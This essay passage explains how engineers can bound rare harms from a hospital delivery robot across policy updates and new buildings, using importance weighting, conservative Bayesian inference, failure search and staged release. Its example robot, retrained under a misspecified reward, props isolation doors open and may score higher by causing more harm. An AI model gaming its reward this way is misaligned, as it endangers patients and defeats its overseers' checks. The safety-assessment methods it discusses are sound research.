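This is the importance-weighting identity. A shift that is ten times as likely under the new policy counts ten times.

The probability of a shift is the product of the robot's choices and the environment's responses. If the environment stays the same, its responses cancel out, which leaves

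$$W(\tau) = \prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The engineers therefore need to know how likely each policy was to choose each action, but don't need a model of how air moves through the ward. He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, use the same kind of product to correct for the disturbances they choose when training robots. They note that this correction is valid only if everything else about the transitions stays the same.

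If $W$ never exceeds some number $B$, the new expected harm is at most $B$ times the old one. For example, suppose 10,000 clean shifts support an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the old risk. If no course of events becomes more than ten times as likely, the new risk is at most 3 in 1,000. The quantilizer's guarantee is a case of this bound, with $B = 1/q$.

For the retrained robot that always props the door open, the factor is 1,000 and the bound rises to 30%. A direct calculation gives a similar bound. The old robot propped the door open in about ten of its 10,000 shifts, and ten clean shifts give a 95% upper bound of about 26%.

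Small changes can also compound. If the new policy makes each of 80 choices in a shift 1.1 times as likely, the whole sequence becomes about 2,000 times as likely. If the old robot always closed the door, the weight for leaving it open is infinite, so the robot's records contain no evidence about what happens when the door stays open.

Retraining can also cause failures by accident. He et al. trained small neural networks on a classification task with one ordinary rule and ten rare kinds of exception, giving each network the same number of examples. One group trained on all ten kinds of exception but few distinct ordinary cases, while the other trained on only one kind of exception. The first group classified 77.2% of examples correctly in the nine kinds missing from the second group's training, compared with 45.4% for the second group. But the first group's accuracy on ordinary cases was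 70.8%, compared with 92.4% for the second. For this reason, He et al. keep a robot's original policy and switch to a specially trained one only when a model predicts a high risk of failure.

### Changes in the environment

Some changes in the environment only alter how often the robot meets situations it has already encountered. Suppose 500 of the robot's 10,000 shifts were in wards with isolation rooms, and both harms that staff recorded happened there. The overall rate was 2 harms in 10,000 shifts. In a new hospital where half the shifts are in such wards, the engineers can expect a rate of $0.5 \times 2/500$, or 20 harms in 10,000 shifts.

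This works only if the isolation rooms in both hospitals are alike. If the new building has weaker extraction fans, the same action has different consequences, and the environment's responses no longer cancel out of $W$. To correct for this, the engineers would have to know how the responses had changed.

A robot's results can change drastically between environments. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026), a preprint from a company that makes testing software, reports on a model that controls a robot arm from images and written instructions. The same trained model succeeded in 97.65% of attempts in one simulator and in none of 68 industrial scenarios in another. All seven models of this type scored zero in the second simulator, while a hand-written controller completed every scenario. The zero scores could partly come from how the test connected the models to the simulator, so other researchers would need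 to repeat the test.

### Heavy-tailed harms

Changing the policy or building can also affect how severe harms are. This effect is hard to measure when severity has a heavy tail, meaning that very large harms are rare but not rare enough to ignore.

For example, suppose every harm has a severity of at least 1 point, and the probability that it exceeds $s$ points is $s^{-1.1}$. Half of all harms are then below about 1.9 points, but the average is 11. Only 1 harm in 2,000 exceeds 1,000 points, yet these account for half of the expected harm. A hospital's first 200 recorded harms would have a 90% chance of including none this severe. If the exponent were 1 or less, the expected severity would be infinite, and the average of the hospital's records would never converge.

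The bound from importance weighting doesn't solve this problem, because it multiplies the old expected harm, which the hospital doesn't know. Engineers can do better by physically limiting severity. A robot too light and slow to cause a fatal collision has a known ceiling $M$ on the harm from any one collision, so the expected harm is at most $M$ times the probability of a collision. Infections have no such ceiling, since one patient can infect others.

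### When the acceptable rate is very low

Aviation engineers have long faced the problem of proving very low failure rates. In their NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system whose allowed probability of failure is one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, a single copy would run for about 1.1 million years on average before it failed. Even 10,000 copies running at once would take about 114 years to produce one failure, which is too few for a precise estimate.

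They also examine whether engineers could extrapolate from the improvement after each repair. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs. But at ten inputs a second, just finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, likewise argue that testing usually can't demonstrate such reliability. They add that combining tests with other evidence helps, but not enough.

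The hospital's limit of one serious loss of containment in a million eight-hour shifts is about 1.25 in 10 million per hour. This is almost as strict as what Butler and Finelli call "ultrareliability", a rate below 1 in 10 million. Regular updates make the limit even harder to verify. If the engineers release a new version every month, a hundred robots complete about 9,000 shifts with each version. Even if no serious loss occurred in those shifts, the engineers could only bound that version's rate at about 1 in 3,000 shifts.

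### Conservative Bayesian inference

A Bayesian calculation can also include what engineers knew about a system before testing it. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) argue in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that such knowledge could substantially strengthen the evidence from road tests if a car's design justifies high expectations.

An ordinary Bayesian calculation requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and choosing these probabilities for mathematical convenience can build in unjustified confidence. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a statement that the evidence supports, such as being 90% sure that the risk is at most 1 in 100,000 per shift. The result is the lowest confidence given by any set of probabilities that fits the statement.

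Suppose the engineers have confidence $\theta$ that the risk is at most $\epsilon$, and want to show that it is at most a larger value $p$. After $n$ clean shifts, their confidence in $p$ is at least

$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

In the worst case, all of $\theta$ lies exactly at $\epsilon$ and the rest lies just above $p$, where a clean record is the weakest evidence against it.

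With $\theta = 0.9$, $\epsilon$ at 1 in 100,000 and $p$ at 1 in 10,000, about 8,300 clean shifts give 95% confidence, compared with 30,000 without the prior knowledge. For a limit of one in a million, engineers who were 90% sure the risk was below one in 10 million would need 830,000 shifts instead of 3 million. A hundred robots would finish these in under eight years instead of 27, which is still too slow for software that changes every month.

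The prior confidence can also be wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how badly a safety assessment can fail. Strigini (2025), in slides for a June workshop, gives an example in which engineers are 90% sure that the risk is 1 in 10 million, but it might otherwise be 1 in 100. The expected risk is then about 1 in 1,000, nearly all of it from the 10% doubt. Operation without surprises reduces the doubt, but more slowly for smaller risks. A thousand missions without surprises would almost rule out a risk of 1 in 100, but would still happen 37% of the time if the risk were 1 in 1,000.

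### Carrying confidence over to a new version

Standard methods assume that the probability of failure stays the same, so any change to the system means starting the estimate again. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* therefore requires testing the same software version that the reliability claim covers, and some road testing for each new version.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, look for conditions under which evidence from an old version of a system can support confidence in a new one. Being 90% confident that updates generally make a system no less safe isn't enough, because with only this assumption, a longer clean record for the old version can eventually reduce the guaranteed confidence in the new one. The assumption allows harmful updates to be concentrated among old versions that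 were extremely safe, and a long clean record suggests that the old version was one of those.

They therefore require "unconditional improvement", which means that the new version is at least as safe as the old one with probability $\phi$, whatever the old version's true failure rate was. If $\phi$ is 0.95, a long enough failure-free record for the old version can justify up to 95% confidence in the new one before it has operated at all.

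Adding an independent safety monitor can meet this condition, because the new system then fails only in cases where the old one would also have failed. Adding a pressure alarm to the isolation room might meet it. Retraining the robot to deliver faster would not, because under a misspecified reward the robot may score higher by causing more harm.

### Searching for failures

Engineers can also search for dangerous situations instead of waiting for them. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), DeepMind researchers tested a simulated racing car and a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. They trained a neural network to predict which starting conditions would lead to failure. The final agents failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so the network learned from earlier, weaker versions of each agent. The researchers then generated many random starting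 conditions and tested the ones the network rated most dangerous.

For the typical racing car, finding a crash took 1,000 random tests but only 5 with the search. The humanoid fell about once in 110,000 random tests, while the search found a fall after 33 tests. Since the humanoid had trained for only 300,000 episodes, even a large set of random tests could easily have missed the problem.

Uesato and colleagues deliberately choose dangerous conditions to test, so they use importance weights to correct their estimate of how often failures happen. If a starting condition is 100 times as common in the test as in normal use, each failure there counts as one hundredth of a failure. They could estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three, at 95% confidence, after 15,000 tests, while random testing needed 510,000. The estimate becomes unreliable if the predictor overlooks a dangerous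 condition, because the test then rarely includes it. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is insufficient if the final agent's failures look nothing like those of its weaker versions.

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, searched for failures in commercial planning software for a self-driving truck, using a simulation where another vehicle cuts in front of it. Both of their methods add errors to the truck's estimate of the other vehicle's position. Adaptive stress testing trains a second agent to cause collisions using errors that are as likely as possible. Diffusion-based failure sampling repeatedly generates sequences of errors, keeps those that bring the vehicles closest together, and retrains on them.

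| Method | Simulated runs | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | 0% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 300 | 3.1% |

An adversary chose the errors behind the 94.6%, so that figure isn't a crash rate for the truck. The random test is better evidence about frequency. It produced no collisions, which gives an upper bound of about 0.15% on the crash rate in this situation. That bound depends on the assumed errors, which Warner and colleagues set at an upper limit on what a suitable sensor would produce, without measuring a real one. Diffusion-based sampling found fewer collisions, but they were more varied and involved more likely errors. Of its nine collisions, four were physically unavoidable by the time the truck could have braked, and the other five were due to the planner.

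Robot arms can fail because of unfamiliar objects as well as faulty sensors. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) searches for small changes to an object's shape that make a robot fail at grasping, inserting parts or opening drawers. Finding an input that causes a failure doesn't show how often that failure occurs, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out for language models.

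All of these searches need a way to recognize failure, so they are better at finding new ways to cause a known harm than at finding new kinds of harm. The truck tests used a collision label and the distance between vehicles, and the humanoid failed if its head dropped below a fixed height. Engineers searching for collisions in a simulated hospital would never discover that the open door is dangerous. If they searched for losses of pressure instead, and the simulator included the airflow, they might discover that the robot can also cause one by parking against the extraction grille.

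Engineers could use a broader detector, such as one that flags any unusual reading from the building's sensors, and ask hospital staff to review what it flags. This would catch more kinds of harm but also produce many false alarms, and it would still miss anything the sensors don't measure.

### Forecasting from the riskiest cases

A test with no failures may still reveal near-failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict whether a language model that behaves well in a small test will do something harmful when far more people use it.

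A language model can respond differently each time it receives the same query, so each query has some probability $p$ of producing the harmful behaviour. Jones and colleagues estimate this probability for every test query and look at the highest values. If $Q(n)$ is the probability that only 1 query in $n$ exceeds, they assume that for large $n$

$$-\ln Q(n) = k\,n^{-b},$$

with $k$ and $b$ fitted to the ten riskiest queries in the test. For example, suppose $Q(100)$ is 1 in 10,000 and $Q(1{,}000)$ is 1 in 1,000. The left side falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a drop of a quarter. Two more drops of a quarter bring it to 3.9 at 100,000 queries, so the riskiest of 100,000 queries should produce the behaviour about 2% of the time.

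Forecasts about misuse that used 900 queries to predict the risk among 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% of forecasts for the riskiest query were that close. The method underestimated the riskiest query's risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

To use this method for a delivery robot, engineers would have to repeat the same situation many times. They can send a language model the same query thousands of times, but they can't reset a hospital ward to exactly the same state. They could use a simulator instead, if it reproduces the rare events accurately. The method also requires the test situations to come from the same distribution as those in real use. Jones and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, and a new policy or building would break it.

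For the estimates to hold, the rare harms must also have the same causes as the near-failures in the test. A robot that comes closer and closer to people might show a smooth trend towards collisions. But a failed extraction fan can turn an ordinary delivery into a loss of containment, and tests with a working fan would show no sign of it. As with failure search, someone also has to define the behaviour in advance, as Jones and colleagues did when they looked for specific harmful answers or keywords.

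### After release

A hospital can limit the damage from a wrong estimate by introducing the robot gradually. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, propose using safe operation at each stage to justify a larger one next, while keeping the risk acceptable throughout. After 10,000 clean shifts, the upper bound on the rate of harmful events is 3 in 10,000 shifts, so the next 1,000 shifts should bring at most 0.3 harmful events on average. If the hospital accepts that level, each stage can be a tenth as long as all the clean experience before it. Early on, staff could accompany the robot and close any door it leaves open.

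Before an update takes control, engineers could let it choose actions in the background while the old version drives the robot. If the old version props the isolation door open in 1 shift in 1,000 and the new one would do so in every shift, a single day with a hundred robots would reveal the difference. The engineers would need to compare how often each version leaves doors open, but they wouldn't need to know that an open door is dangerous. They couldn't observe what would have followed from the new version's choice, because the old version closed the door.

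Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, discuss the same difficulty for systems that monitor self-driving cars. If a monitor makes a car brake and no accident follows, that doesn't prove the braking was necessary, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without it.

They also show that records with too little detail can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when analysts try to use them cautiously. In one of their examples, a monitor makes four errors in 50,000 decisions: two needless interventions and two missed dangers. A log that recorded only the total number of errors would hide this difference. Likewise, a hospital's log should show whether the robot or a visitor left a door open, and for how long.

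The hospital also needs to look for incidents that don't fit any existing category. Staff could report anything odd in their own words, and someone from outside the engineering team could read the reports. Engineers could then keep a separate count for each version of the kinds of incident seen only once, because a new version can fail in new ways even when total incidents fall.

Frequent updates are especially hard to assess when harms take a long time to appear. If someone develops tuberculosis six months after an exposure, a robot updated monthly will have changed six times by then. The hospital should record which version worked in which ward each day, so that investigators can link a late illness to the version running at the time of exposure.
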